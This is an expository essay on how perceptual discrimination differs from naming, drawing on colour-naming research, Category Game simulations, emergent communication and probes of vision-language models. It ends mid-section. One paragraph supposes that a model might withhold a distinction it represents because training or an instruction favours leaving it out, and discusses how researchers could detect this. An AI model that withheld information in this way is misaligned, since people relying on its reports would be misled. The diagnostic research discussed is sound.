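# Perceptual discrimination and shared communicative categories: what an AI model represents and what it reports

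## Telling things apart and naming them

Most people can see the difference between two green paint samples when one is slightly yellower. If someone asks what colour each sample is, they answer "green" both times. Both answers are correct and honest, because "green" covers a wide range of shades and the person asked only for the colour.

Psychologists treat the two tasks as tests of different abilities. *Discrimination* means telling two stimuli (whatever the experimenter presents, such as colours, sounds or pictures) apart, whether or not they have different names. *Identification* means assigning a stimulus to a named category. The distinction has also become useful in studying AI models, because researchers can look for information inside a model directly and sometimes find differences that its answers leave out. Such a model may resemble the person with the two greens, or it may have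 some other fault, since several different faults produce the same answers.

### Many shades, few words

The usual unit of discrimination is the just noticeable difference (JND), the smallest change in a stimulus that an observer can detect, by a common convention, at least half the time. One way to measure it for colour is to show people four coloured circles and ask which one is different. Aizenman, Goll and colleagues (2026), in *Swiping colors in virtual reality*, used thresholds from a similar task to choose the hues for a game where players slice approaching cubes with a blue or a green saber. The border between blue and green is the hue at which a player picks the two sabers equally often. Neighbouring hues in the game are 1.5 JNDs apart, and the basic set has three hues on the green side of the border. A player can therefore tell neighbouring greens apart, even though the green saber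 suits all three.

Speech works in a similar way. *Examining the Relationship Between Speech Perception, Production Distinctness, and Production Variability* describes two standard tasks for studying it. In an *identification task*, a listener hears a sound and labels it. In a *discrimination task*, a listener hears two sounds and says whether they are the same. People can tell apart vowels that they give the same label. They are much better at telling two consonants apart when they give them different labels, which psychologists call categorical perception.

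Aizenman and colleagues cite estimates of how many colours people can discriminate, which range from one thousand to two million depending on experimental conditions. Even the lowest estimate far exceeds the number of basic colour terms, the words that most speakers of a language use consistently for a colour category. Puglisi, Baronchelli and Loreto, in *Cultural route to the emergence of linguistic categories*, put the usual number in many languages at about ten. English has eleven, according to *Categorical colour geometry*, and an individual speaker ordinarily uses only about 30 colour names in total, although counts that include phrases like "light pink" run into the thousands.

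Ten basic colour categories is a high count for much of the world. Kay and Maffi, in *Number of Non-Derived Basic Colour Categories*, give counts for 119 languages, most of them unwritten. Only 19 have nine or more, and the most common count is six or slightly above. More than half of the surveyed languages have a single term for green and blue together. Their speakers would give a green paint sample and a blue one the same name, but that would not show that the two looked alike to them.

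A small vocabulary works because speaker and listener share it. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, describe a word as an index into a codebook, a lookup table that a community maintains. The word "car" takes a few bytes, while a photograph of a car takes a few hundred thousand. The listener fills in the rest from private experience, so the car they picture differs slightly from the speaker's. Puglisi and colleagues found the same two levels, fine private distinctions and a coarse shared vocabulary, in simulated agents that play a naming game called the Category Game.

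### Sensitivity and threshold

A lack of vocabulary is only one reason an observer might not report a distinction. Suppose an observer knows what "bluish" means. An experimenter shows one paint sample at a time, either A, a plain green, or B, a slightly bluer green, and asks whether it looks bluish. Each look produces an internal signal of bluishness, which varies a little from one look to the next. Say the signal averages 10 for A and 12 for B, with a standard deviation of 1 for both.

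The observer's *sensitivity* is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. Psychologists write it d′, pronounced "d-prime", and here it is 2. To answer, the observer also needs a *decision threshold*, the signal level above which the answer is "yes". With a threshold of 11, halfway between the averages, the observer says "yes" to about 84% of the B samples and 16% of the A samples. If the threshold rises to 15, sample B passes it about once in 740 looks and sample A almost never, so the observer says "no" to practically everything.

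The observer's eyesight has not changed. If the experimenter puts the two samples side by side and asks which is bluer, the threshold no longer matters, and the observer picks B about 92% of the time.

Two formulas pull these quantities apart. Let H be the share of B samples that get a "yes" (the hit rate) and F the share of A samples that get one (the false alarm rate). The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

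d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The second quantity, c, measures how far the threshold is from the midpoint between the two averages, and a positive value means the observer leans towards "no". With the threshold at 11, z(H) is 1 and z(F) is −1, so d′ is 2 and c is 0. With the threshold at 15, they are −3 and −5, so d′ is still 2 but c rises to 4. In practice, though, the strict observer would probably never say "yes" in a hundred trials. Both rates would then be zero, where z has no finite value, so the experimenter couldn't calculate d′ or c and would have to ask a different question.

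Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested people who seemed to have missed something in plain view. Participants judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial an unexpected red line appeared near the edge of the display. Afterwards, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. The experimenters then told the participants there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those who had denied noticing anything, 63.6% chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

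To measure the threshold as well, the team ran trials with no unexpected object and asked the same question. In their fifth experiment, 71% of the people shown an unexpected object said they had noticed something, as did 7.2% of the people shown none. Those rates give a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0.45, which is a clear bias towards answering "no". Each person took part in only one such trial, so the figures describe the group and cannot show how much any one person saw.

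### Looking inside a model

A neural network processes its input in a series of steps called *layers*. Each layer takes in lists of numbers and computes new ones, called *activations*. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, also has a *vision encoder* that turns each small patch of an image into a list of numbers.

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) describes how a vision-language model (VLM) answers a question about a picture. A conversion step turns the vision encoder's output into visual tokens, which the language model processes alongside the words of the question. After the last layer, an output head gives every entry in the model's vocabulary a score, or *logit*, and the model normally writes the entry with the highest logit. In most current VLMs, the visual tokens come before the question and no token can use information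 from later tokens, so the activations of a visual token hold information from the picture alone.

For a yes/no question, the logits are a close counterpart to the observer's signal of bluishness. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) subtract the logit for NO from the logit for YES to get a single number for each item. If the model has to choose between those two words, it answers YES whenever the number is above zero, so zero is the decision threshold. The model's sensitivity depends on how well the numbers for true items are separated from the numbers for false ones.

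To look earlier in a model's processing, researchers use a *probe*, a small classifier or similarity test that they apply to activations to see what information they hold. To build a classifier, they run the model on many labeled inputs, record the activations at some layer, and fit a simple rule that predicts the label from the activations. They then test the rule on new inputs. Villuri and colleagues use logical arguments as inputs and test each probe on a form of argument that was not in its training data.

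Some probes need no training. In *VLMs Need Words*, for example, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) mark a reference point in one image and four candidate points in another. They compare the activations at the reference point with those at each candidate, and count an item as correct if the most similar candidate is the true match.

The *logit lens* applies the model's output head to the activations at an intermediate layer, as if the model were about to write a word at that point. When Shahgir and colleagues did this for a picture of a star, the top word changed from "triangle" to "pointed" to "star" over successive layers. The method is good at detecting a name as it forms. It is poor at finding a distinction that no word marks, because it shows only words, so a probe is better for that.

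### Five explanations for a missing distinction

Suppose a probe picks the right match on 80 items out of 100 and the model's own answers are right on only 50. The difference, here 30 percentage points, is a *representation-output gap*. Gaps in this direction are well known in VLMs. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) found that VLMs do worse on visual tasks than a direct readout of their own vision encoders. One possible explanation, suggested by the example of the two greens, is that the model represents the distinction but the vocabulary has no word for it. There are four other possible explanations, and more than one can be true of the same model.

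Shahgir and colleagues argue that VLMs match things across images largely by naming them, and so do badly with things that have no familiar name, such as the joint between a bicycle's head tube and top tube. A wider gap between what a model represents and what it reports for unnamed items than for named ones would support this explanation, especially if the gap narrowed once the model had learned made-up names for the unnamed items. The comparison is fair only if the named and unnamed items are equally hard to tell apart by eye, since a star may simply be easier to recognise than a squiggle.

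**A misplaced threshold.** Here the model has the words it needs, and its output scores separate the cases, but the scores all fall on the same side of the decision threshold. Villuri and colleagues describe a small language model that answers YES to 1,200 logic questions in a row, although half call for NO. If the threshold is misplaced, the logits should rank the items correctly, and moving the threshold by one fixed amount should correct most of the answers. This is one outcome of the three-way diagnosis they propose for failed answers.

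**Information that is encoded but not used.** Veikherman and colleagues give the example of a model that sees a red traffic light and answers "green". Vocabulary is not the problem, because "red" is a common word. Either the model's activations don't encode the light's colour, or they do but this has no effect on the answer. The second possibility gains support if a probe recovers the colour from the activations, no shift of threshold recovers it from the output logits, and a change that helps the model use the information, such as directing more of its attention to the traffic light, corrects the answer. The probe result alone is not enough, because activations can contain information that doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

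A person or model may also withhold a distinction that is available for the answer because something favours leaving it out. Nartker and colleagues suggest that participants might not report the unexpected line because they may then have to describe it, or because they worry that the experimenters will think they weren't giving the main task their full attention. Training or an instruction could have a similar effect in a model. Withholding would show up as an answer that changes with the consequences of giving it while the probe's reading stays the same. It is easy to confuse with a misplaced threshold, since a participant who is afraid of looking inattentive may just need stronger evidence before saying "yes". To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to remove the motive and see whether the threshold moves.

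Veikherman and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed by using an irrelevant cue or miss information that is present. A probe can also have an easier task than the model. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, raises this objection to probes that compare activations at points a researcher has marked in advance, because the model has to find those points itself. If the second image contains an exact copy of the shape, such a probe does little more than check that the pixels match. A score that holds up when the images are replaced with plain grey would be a sign of a faulty probe, as would a gap between probe and model that disappears once the probe gets only what the model has to work with when it answers.

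## Simulated agents that build a shared vocabulary

The Category Game, which Puglisi and colleagues published in 2008, simulates a population of agents that start with no categories or words and play a naming game in pairs. No agent can inspect another's categories, and nobody tells the agents what to call anything. Over time, each agent develops a hundred or more private distinctions, while the population comes to share only ten or twenty words. The researchers can read every category boundary and word list, so they know exactly which distinctions an agent makes and which ones its words leave out. They would have to infer both for a person or a large AI model.

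### The rules of the game

Each stimulus is a number between 0 and 1, which can stand for a hue on the colour spectrum. An agent divides this range into intervals called *perceptual categories*. These categories are private, so two agents can have boundaries in different places. Each category has a list of words, which may be empty or contain several competing words. At the start, every agent has one category that covers the whole range and has no words.

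In each game, the program picks two agents at random, a speaker and a hearer, and shows both of them the same two or more objects. One object is the *topic*, and only the speaker knows which. Any two objects in a scene are more than a minimum distance apart. This distance, d_min, represents the limit of the agents' eyesight, much as the JND does for people. Baronchelli, Loreto and Puglisi (2013), in *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals*, give the full procedure:

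1. The speaker checks whether the topic is the only object in its category. If it isn't, the speaker splits the category halfway between the topic and the nearest other object, on each side where there is one. Every new category keeps the old words and gets one newly invented word.
2. The speaker says a word for the topic's category. If that category has already featured in a successful game, the speaker repeats the word that worked. Otherwise it uses the newly invented one.
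3. The hearer looks for categories that have this word on their list and contain an object from the scene. If this leaves one object, the hearer points to it. If it leaves several, the hearer picks one at random, and if it leaves none, the hearer signals that it can't guess.
4. The speaker points to the topic. If the hearer has no category that contains the topic alone, it makes one by the same midpoint rule.
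5. After a failure, the hearer adds the speaker's word to its category for the topic. After a success, both agents delete every other word from theirs.

### A failed game and a successful one

For example, agent A has a category that runs from 0.50 to 1, with the words "mip" and "tol". Agent B has already split this region into two categories, one from 0.45 to 0.66 and another from 0.66 to 1, and the upper one has the word "tol".

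A is the speaker. The objects are at 0.62 and 0.80, and the topic is 0.80. Both objects fall into A's category, so A splits it at the midpoint, (0.62 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.71. The two new categories inherit "mip" and "tol". The lower one also gets the new word "dax", and the upper one gets "rud". Since the upper category has never been used in a successful game, A says "rud". B doesn't have that word, so the game fails. A then points to 0.80. B's upper category contains 0.80 but not 0.62, so B doesn't split it and adds "rud" to its list.

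Later the two agents meet again, with A as the speaker, objects at 0.55 and 0.90, and 0.90 as the topic. A already has a category that contains only the topic, and says "rud" again. This time B finds the word in its upper category, which contains only 0.90, and points to it. A deletes "mip" and "tol" from its upper category, and B deletes "tol". Both now have "rud" as the only name for the upper end of the range, even though A's category starts at 0.71 and B's at 0.66.

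In a population, almost every game fails at first, because each split introduces a word that only one agent knows. Puglisi and colleagues found that the number of words per category rises to a peak and then falls to one, as agents delete competing words after successful games. The success rate levels off after roughly 500 games per agent. It ended above 80% in all their simulations and above 90% in most.

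### Why agents with different categories understand each other

Those success rates are surprisingly high, given how poorly the agents' categories match. To measure the match between two agents, Puglisi and colleagues draw both sets of boundaries on the same line, which cuts it into a set of combined categories. If l is the width of a category, the overlap between A and B is:

o = 2 Σ l² (combined) / [Σ l² (A) + Σ l² (B)]

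When the boundaries coincide, the three sums are equal and the overlap is 1. A mismatch cuts categories into smaller pieces, which lowers the sum of squares in the numerator. For example, if A's only boundary were at 0.71 and B's were at 0.66, the combined categories would be 0.66, 0.05 and 0.29 wide, and the overlap would be about 0.92. In the simulations, the average overlap of perceptual categories across all pairs of agents levelled off at only 60% to 70%.

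The explanation is a process that Puglisi and colleagues call *word contagion*. Suppose A and B have now settled on "dax" for their lower categories, which run from 0.50 to 0.71 for A and from 0.45 to 0.66 for B. A hue of 0.68 lies between their upper boundaries, so A calls it "dax" and B calls it "rud".

A is the speaker again, the objects are at 0.20 and 0.68, and the topic is 0.68. A says "dax". B's "dax" category contains neither object, so B can't guess. A points to 0.68, and B adds "dax" to its upper category alongside "rud". If the next topic also falls in the gap, for example at 0.70, A says "dax", B points to the right object, and B deletes "rud". B now uses "dax" for everything from 0.45 to 1.

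B still has a boundary at 0.66 and can tell the two sides apart, but it uses the same word for both. A group of neighbouring perceptual categories that share one word is a *linguistic category*. The linguistic categories that the agents share make up the *communicative layer*, the part of an agent's knowledge that it can report to others.

This contagion often fails. If a topic at 0.90 comes up between the two games, A says "rud", B understands, and B deletes "dax" from its upper category. The gap is 0.05 wide and B's upper category is 0.34 wide, so if topics are evenly spread and A always speaks, the next topic in that category falls in the gap only about 15% of the time. A narrower gap makes contagion rarer. Even after B adopts "dax", A still calls 0.90 "rud", so B may learn "rud" again. A merger lasts only if the rest of the population makes it too.

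Over many games, contagion gives the same name to the categories on either side of a boundary on which agents disagree. When Puglisi and colleagues counted only the boundaries between categories with different names, the overlap rose above 90%. They also examined ten random agents from one population of 100 after ten million games, and all ten used the same names.

Overlap rises partly because the same boundary offset matters less when categories are wider. If every category has width w and two agents' boundaries are all offset by a distance δ, the overlap is 1 − 2(δ/w) + 2(δ/w)², ignoring the ends of the range. An offset of 0.0015 gives an overlap of about 65% with 150 categories and about 96% with 15. The boundaries that keep their names therefore don't have to be more precise than the ones that lose them. But the agents do have to keep names on the same boundaries, and they do so without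 anyone coordinating them.

A vocabulary of this size is also usually enough because the objects in a scene tend to be far apart. With 15 linguistic categories of equal width and two objects at random positions, both objects fall into the same category about 7% of the time. The hearer then guesses and is right half the time, so the small vocabulary lowers the success rate by only 3 or 4 percentage points. If every scene contained two neighbouring greens, the same words would be almost useless. A high success rate is therefore a poor measure of how much of an agent's perception its words convey.

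### How much of the result the rules build in

The agents' fine distinctions follow fairly directly from the rules. An agent keeps splitting categories until no two objects that can appear together share one, which takes at least 1/d_min categories but fewer than 2/d_min. With a d_min of 0.01, each agent ends up with between 100 and 200 perceptual categories. The game never merges them, so an agent can't lose a distinction once it has made it.

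The small number of words is more interesting because no rule sets it. Puglisi and colleagues point out that in earlier models the number of linguistic categories grew in proportion to 1/d_min, so agents with finer perception needed more words. In the Category Game, that link weakens as d_min shrinks. After enough games, agents with very fine perception have about as many words as agents with somewhat coarser perception.

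The number of words depends on when the researchers count them. Any state with more than one linguistic category is unstable in principle, so the vocabulary would keep shrinking if the simulation ran long enough, but it shrinks extremely slowly, much as glass takes a very long time to settle. Baronchelli and colleagues treat the long plateau, which lasts from around 10,000 to about a million games per agent, as the finished vocabulary. This is reasonable because no human language has had unlimited time to settle either, but it means the model explains a long-lasting vocabulary rather than a permanent one.

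The agents' linguistic categories depend on their environment as well as their perception. When Puglisi and colleagues drew the stimuli from the hues in photographs of natural scenes, the agents developed narrower categories for the more common hues.

### When words change the categories

Three years before the Category Game appeared in print, Steels and Belpaeme's *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language* reported a simulation with a different outcome. Its agents see 1,269 Munsell chips, a standard set of colour samples, as points in a three-dimensional colour space. Each category is a small neural network that responds most strongly to colours near certain points, and a chip belongs to the category whose network responds most strongly to it.

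Each agent first plays a *discrimination game* alone. It sees four chips and has to place one of them, the topic, in a category that contains none of the others. If it can't, it adds a category or extends an existing one. Ten agents learned to do this almost perfectly within 1,000 games, but their categories differed.

Steels and Belpaeme then added a *guessing game*, in which a speaker plays the discrimination game and names the resulting category, and a hearer tries to pick out the topic. Each link between a word and a category has a strength between 0 and 1. A success adds 0.1 to the link the agents used and weakens competing links, while a failure subtracts 0.1 from the link they used. A success also strengthens the category, which makes it more likely to survive. This feedback, which the Category Game lacks, lets words influence how an agent divides up the colours. The agents reached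 a success rate of about 90%.

To compare agents, Steels and Belpaeme calculated a *category variance*, the average distance between two agents' sets of categories, which is zero if the sets are identical. Among agents that played only the discrimination game, it was only slightly lower within a population (9.2 to 9.8) than across populations (10.1 to 11.3). Among agents that also talked to each other, it was 0.30 to 0.55 within a population and 3.8 to 6.1 across populations. *Implications for memetics* (Blackmore, 2005) pointed out that different words win in different runs of the simulation, and that the winning words then influence which colour concepts the agents adopt.

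A probe of an agent from the Category Game should therefore find many more distinctions than the agent has words. In one of Steels and Belpaeme's agents, it should find internal categories that largely match the vocabulary, because the two developed together. Both kinds of agent can communicate, so a shared vocabulary alone is not evidence that a speaker has finer distinctions than its words express.

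*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the simulation alongside commentaries by other researchers. In one of the most critical, *Language and the game of life*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2005) argued that discriminating is a relative judgement about things that are present together, while categorising is an absolute judgement about what kind of thing something is. A forager who finds a single mushroom has to decide whether it is edible without others to compare it with. Harnad also thought that colour was a poor example of a category, because it has few dimensions, depends heavily on innate equipment and, unlike a chair, is hard to describe in other words. He added that people don't need language to pick out an object they can both see, since they can point to it. In his view, language is useful because it lets people teach each other new categories by combining the names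 of old ones.

In their reply to the commentaries, Steels and Belpaeme said they wanted to know how agents could coordinate their categories well enough to communicate, not to explain the evolution of language. They defended the guessing game as a model of one basic use of language, drawing attention to something, as when a person tells a companion not to eat the yellow mushrooms. They also disagreed that categories are absolute, arguing that if every mushroom in view is yellow, the word "yellow" doesn't help, and the speaker needs a finer distinction or a different property.

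The reply convincingly explains what the simulation was for, but Harnad's point about description still limits what one can infer from either simulation. A person who uses the same word for two greens can still call one of them "the slightly yellower one", while an agent with one word for both has no other way to report the difference.

Another commentator, Kimberly Jameson, argued in *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations* that the simulation left out much of the variation in how people see and categorise colour. All the agents had identical eyesight. In response, Steels and Belpaeme reported an experiment by Joris Bleys, who gave each agent its own random distortion of the colour space. Five populations of 20 such agents communicated about as successfully as five populations with uniform eyesight. Their category variance was 6.45, compared with 3.18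 for the uniform populations. Apparently, agents can understand each other about as well even when their categories differ twice as much, which fits the gap between overlap and communicative success in the Category Game.

### Adding human colour vision

In the original Category Game, d_min is the same everywhere, but people can detect smaller changes of wavelength in some parts of the spectrum than in others. In *Modeling the emergence of universality in color naming patterns*, Baronchelli, Gong and colleagues (2009) replaced the constant d_min with the human JND at each wavelength and compared the resulting vocabularies with real ones.

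The comparison used the World Color Survey, in which about 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages named 330 colour chips. Paul Kay and Terry Regier had already shown that colour terms in these languages are more alike than chance would predict. They located the centre of each term in a colour space, measured its distance to the nearest term in every other language, and added up the distances to get a measure of *dispersion*. When they rotated the languages' colour terms at random around the colour space, the average dispersion was 1.14 times that of the real data.

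Baronchelli and colleagues built simulated "worlds" of 50 separate populations with 50 agents each. Agents had the human JND in some worlds and a flat JND of 0.0143, the human average, in the others. The dispersion in the flat worlds was about 1.14 times that in the human ones, almost exactly the ratio in the survey. Changing the population size, the number of objects in a scene or the length of the simulation changed the result by at most 10%.

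This agreement is impressive for such a simple model, but it concerns a single ratio. Baronchelli and colleagues tried several artificial JND curves in their 2013 paper to find out whether any curve would have produced it. Slight variations on the human curve did well, and more irregular curves did worse. A bell-shaped curve and an upside-down version of the human curve also did worse than the real one, though not dramatically. The shape of the curve clearly matters, but the test doesn't sharply distinguish the human curve from the alternatives.

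The model matches real languages less well on the number of words. When the team simulated 5,000 populations with the human JND, most ended up with 9 to 19 linguistic categories, most commonly 14. That is more than most of the languages in Kay and Maffi's count have, even though the simulation covers only hue and leaves out black, white and grey. The model explains why a vocabulary can stay small when perception is fine-grained, but not why so many languages have even fewer words.

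In the same simulations, populations with identical perception developed very different vocabularies. Categories tended to cluster where the JND was small, but in some populations they fell far from the typical pattern. Chance outcomes in early naming games persist and affect later ones. So even in a model this simple, an agent's perception isn't enough to predict where its words will divide the spectrum.

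Vittorio Loreto, Animesh Mukherjee and Francesca Tria extended the game to let agents add finer words, according to a summary by Baronchelli and colleagues. If the topic and another object have the same name, the agents move to a second level of vocabulary, where they can develop separate names for the two. Baronchelli and colleagues compare this level to the specialised colour terms of painters or textile makers. Agents agreed on basic names soonest where the JND was large, in an order that started with red and resembled the order in which languages tend to acquire basic colour terms. The extension also makes the coarseness of the first level look less like a fixed limit, because the agents already have the distinction and find a word for it when a task requires one.

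### Neural networks that invent a code

The agents in the Category Game have words attached to fixed intervals, so the researchers always know what a word refers to. In *emergent communication*, researchers instead train neural networks to solve a task by exchanging symbols that have no meaning at the start. The symbols acquire their uses during training, and the result can be quite unlike a human vocabulary.

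*How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) examines a game in which two networks, a Sender and a Receiver, see the same two photographs. Each photograph shows a different kind of object, from a set of 463 kinds. The Sender knows which photograph is the target and sends one of 100 symbols to the Receiver, which has to choose the target. Both get a reward if it chooses correctly. In a harder version, the Receiver sees different photographs of the same two kinds of object, so the Sender might have to communicate "beaver" to a Receiver that is looking at a different beaver.

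Both agents receive each photograph as a list of numbers from an image-recognition network, and each converts the list into its own representation. To compare two representations, Bouchacourt and Baroni calculated the similarity of every pair of images in each one, then correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation near 1 means that the same images are alike in both representations. In the same-image game, after successful training, the correlation was 0.98 between the Sender's and the Receiver's representations, but only 0.33 between either agent's representation and the original lists.

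Images of the same kind of object moved further apart, whereas they should have moved closer together if the agents had developed categorical perception and learned to ignore the differences between, for example, one dog and another. The similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 in the original representation to −0.27 in the Sender's, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

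Bouchacourt and Baroni also tested the trained agents on pairs of random noise vectors instead of photographs. Agents from the same-image game chose the target 95% of the time, and agents from the different-image game 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers made the other noise vector the target, the Sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs. The symbols evidently expressed a comparison between the two inputs, somewhat like "the darker one", rather than naming a kind of thing.

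Harnad's distinction between relative and absolute judgements fits this result well. If both players can always see the alternatives, they can win by comparing them, and the game doesn't reward them for identifying anything. An observer who saw only the success rate could easily assume that the agents had words for beavers and telephones.

### Agents with different eyes

Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents shared a source of images and a reward. In *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026) removed the shared reward and gave some pairs of agents different vision encoders. The encoders were already trained and stayed fixed, while the parts of each agent that read and write text started from random values.

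Both agents see a slightly different crop of the same photograph, from a training set of about 118,000. The speaker proposes a caption, a sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100. The listener also writes a caption of its own and calculates how probable its own view of the image is given each of the two. It accepts the speaker's caption with probability

r = min(1, p(view | speaker's caption) / p(view | own caption))

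If the speaker's caption makes the listener's view twice as probable as the listener's own caption does, the listener always accepts it. If it makes the view half as probable, the listener accepts it half the time. The listener then trains on whichever caption it kept, and the agents swap roles. Neither agent has access to the other's representation.

Ochiai and colleagues compared three pairs of agents. In the first pair, both agents had the same version of the DINOv2 encoder. In the second, one agent had a smaller version of DINOv2, and in the third, one agent had MAE, an encoder that learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images. The table gives averages over three runs. The two similarity columns use the same kind of correlation as Bouchacourt and Baroni's study. The next column gives the share of trials in which one agent's caption led to the right image out of ten in the other agent's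 representation. The last column gives the average spread of images that share a caption, measured with the larger DINOv2 encoder, so a higher number means a coarser category.

| Pair of encoders | Similarity of the encoders | Similarity of the captions | Right image out of ten | Spread of images per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same DINOv2 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 75.5% | 0.53 |
| Larger and smaller DINOv2 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 62.0% | 0.51 |
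| DINOv2 and MAE | 0.07 | 0.67 | 35.5% | 0.65 |

Agents could tell each other less when their encoders were less alike. The pair with two sizes of DINOv2 shared 39% fewer captions than the pair with identical encoders, but each caption was about as specific. Perhaps only the categories that both encoders could support survived, or perhaps the mismatch made the remaining categories sharper. Three runs are too few to decide between these explanations. The third pair, with DINOv2 and MAE, shared fewer and coarser captions, but still did better than agents that never accepted each other's captions.

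In the third pair, the shared code also favoured the DINOv2 agent, which matched images to the MAE agent's captions 70.3% of the time. The MAE agent matched images to the DINOv2 agent's captions 47.7% of the time. The captions also followed DINOv2's pattern of similarities more closely than MAE's. The MAE agent's results varied widely between runs, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

In another experiment, with the two sizes of DINOv2, the listener accepted every caption. The agents used only three or four different captions on average, compared with about 91 under the normal rule, and the share of correct images fell from 62.0% to 15.8%. Their captions still had a similarity of 0.77, because with so few captions in use they had few ways to differ. Agreement between speakers, like success at a game, can be high even when the words carry very little information.

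### Negotiated words and inherited words

All of these agents negotiate their vocabulary, whereas a language model learns most of its words from text written by people who had already settled what the words mean. Developers later train the model by rewarding some answers over others, which changes how it uses words but leaves its readers' vocabulary mostly unchanged. Ochiai and colleagues started with untrained text modules to avoid inheriting meanings in this way, so that a caption could acquire meaning only through the exchange.

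In the Category Game, every new distinction comes with a new word, and the word survives if other agents find it useful. The resulting vocabulary suits the agents' own eyesight and the scenes they have to talk about, whereas a language model's vocabulary suits human eyesight and human concerns. If the model's vision encoder separates two textures that people have never needed to name, ordinary text has no word for the difference. The model could invent one, but its readers wouldn't know what it meant, and neither they nor the model would normally learn from the failed exchange. The model may therefore lack words for quite different distinctions than it would if it had negotiated its vocabulary.

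A closer parallel is the newcomer in one of Steels and Belpaeme's experiments. They regularly replaced one agent in a population of five with a new one that had no categories or words. As long as they didn't do this too often, the newcomers quickly picked up the existing vocabulary and communication continued to work. A newcomer inherits its words, as a language model does, but it forms its categories while it learns the words and gets feedback from other agents that point to the objects. The vision encoder in a VLM may have learned its distinctions before the language model was attached, in which case there is less reason to expect those distinctions to match the language model's words.

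The simulated agents also have a much simpler route from perception to speech. A speaker in the Category Game finds the category that contains the topic and says the word for it. It has no decision threshold that could be misplaced and no reward for withholding a distinction. Information is lost between the category and the word only when two categories share a name, so if the agent doesn't report a distinction it has, the cause must be its vocabulary. In a language model, the same omission could have any of the other causes.

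Finally, a language model can combine words, which none of these agents can do. It can call a colour "green, but slightly yellower than the leaf on the left", and it can describe the joint of a bicycle frame without knowing what mechanics call it. Lacking a single word for a distinction is therefore an obstacle only if the model also fails to describe the distinction. Researchers have to test this by asking for a description.

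## Why a shared vocabulary is coarser than perception

A language with a separate word for every shade would allow very precise reports, but it would be hard to learn, and its speakers would often have to choose between words for differences they could barely see. If one word covered all colours, the language would be easy to learn, but speakers couldn't use it to tell each other which colour they meant. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) treat naming as a compromise between these extremes. They measure both sides of the compromise in bits using the *information bottleneck*, a method for compressing a signal while keeping the part of it that matters.

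### The price of a precise word

In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind and wants a listener to think of the same one. Human colour perception is slightly uncertain, so what the speaker has in mind is a range of similar colours, some more probable than others. The model uses these symbols:

- U is the colour, for example one of the 330 chips in the World Color Survey.
- M is the speaker's meaning. Each possible meaning m is a probability distribution over the colours, and p(m) is how often speakers need to convey it.
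- W is the word. A speaker with meaning m chooses word w with probability q(w|m), and p(w) is how often speakers use w overall.

The *complexity* of a vocabulary is I(M;W), the mutual information between meaning and word. This is the number of bits that a listener learns about the speaker's meaning, on average, from hearing the word:

I(M;W) = Σ p(m) q(w|m) log₂ [q(w|m) / p(w)]

The sum runs over every combination of meaning and word. The *accuracy* of the vocabulary, I(W;U), is the number of bits the listener learns about the colour, and its formula is the same with colours in place of meanings. The best vocabulary minimises

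I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

where β is the number of bits of complexity that one bit of accuracy is worth. Accuracy can never exceed complexity, so when β is 1 or less, a single word for everything is as good as any other vocabulary. As β rises, the best vocabulary gets finer, until every colour has its own word.

### Eight shades and two words

Suppose eight equally likely shades range from yellowish green to blue, and the language has two words, "green" for shades 1 to 4 and "blue" for shades 5 to 8. A speaker who sees perfectly can identify the exact shade, which takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The word narrows the candidates from eight to four, so the listener gets only 1 of those bits. The speaker can tell apart all 28 pairs of shades, but 12 of those pairs share a name.

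Now suppose the speaker's perception is slightly uncertain, so that each meaning gives probability 1/2 to one shade and 1/4 to each neighbour. (At the ends of the row, the shade itself gets the missing neighbour's quarter.) The complexity is still 1 bit. However, shades 4 and 5 now get the word for the other side of the border a quarter of the time, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the word for those two shades and none for the other six. The accuracy is therefore 1 − (2/8 × 0.81) = 0.80 bits.

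The table compares vocabularies that divide the row into equal groups. The last two columns give the quantity to minimise, so the lowest number in each column marks the best vocabulary.

| Words | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | Value at β = 1.5 | Value at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.39 | −0.09 | −0.78 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.67 | 0.49 | −0.34 |

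Each doubling of the vocabulary requires one more bit but adds less accuracy than the one before, because the finer words mark differences that the speaker can't see reliably. With eight words, the listener still gets only 1.67 bits, which is all the information the speaker's meaning contains about the shade.

An efficient vocabulary also groups shades that look alike. If one word covered the odd-numbered shades and the other covered the even-numbered ones, the complexity would still be 1 bit, but the accuracy would be less than 0.05 bits.

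### Efficient vocabularies, and why they are also simple

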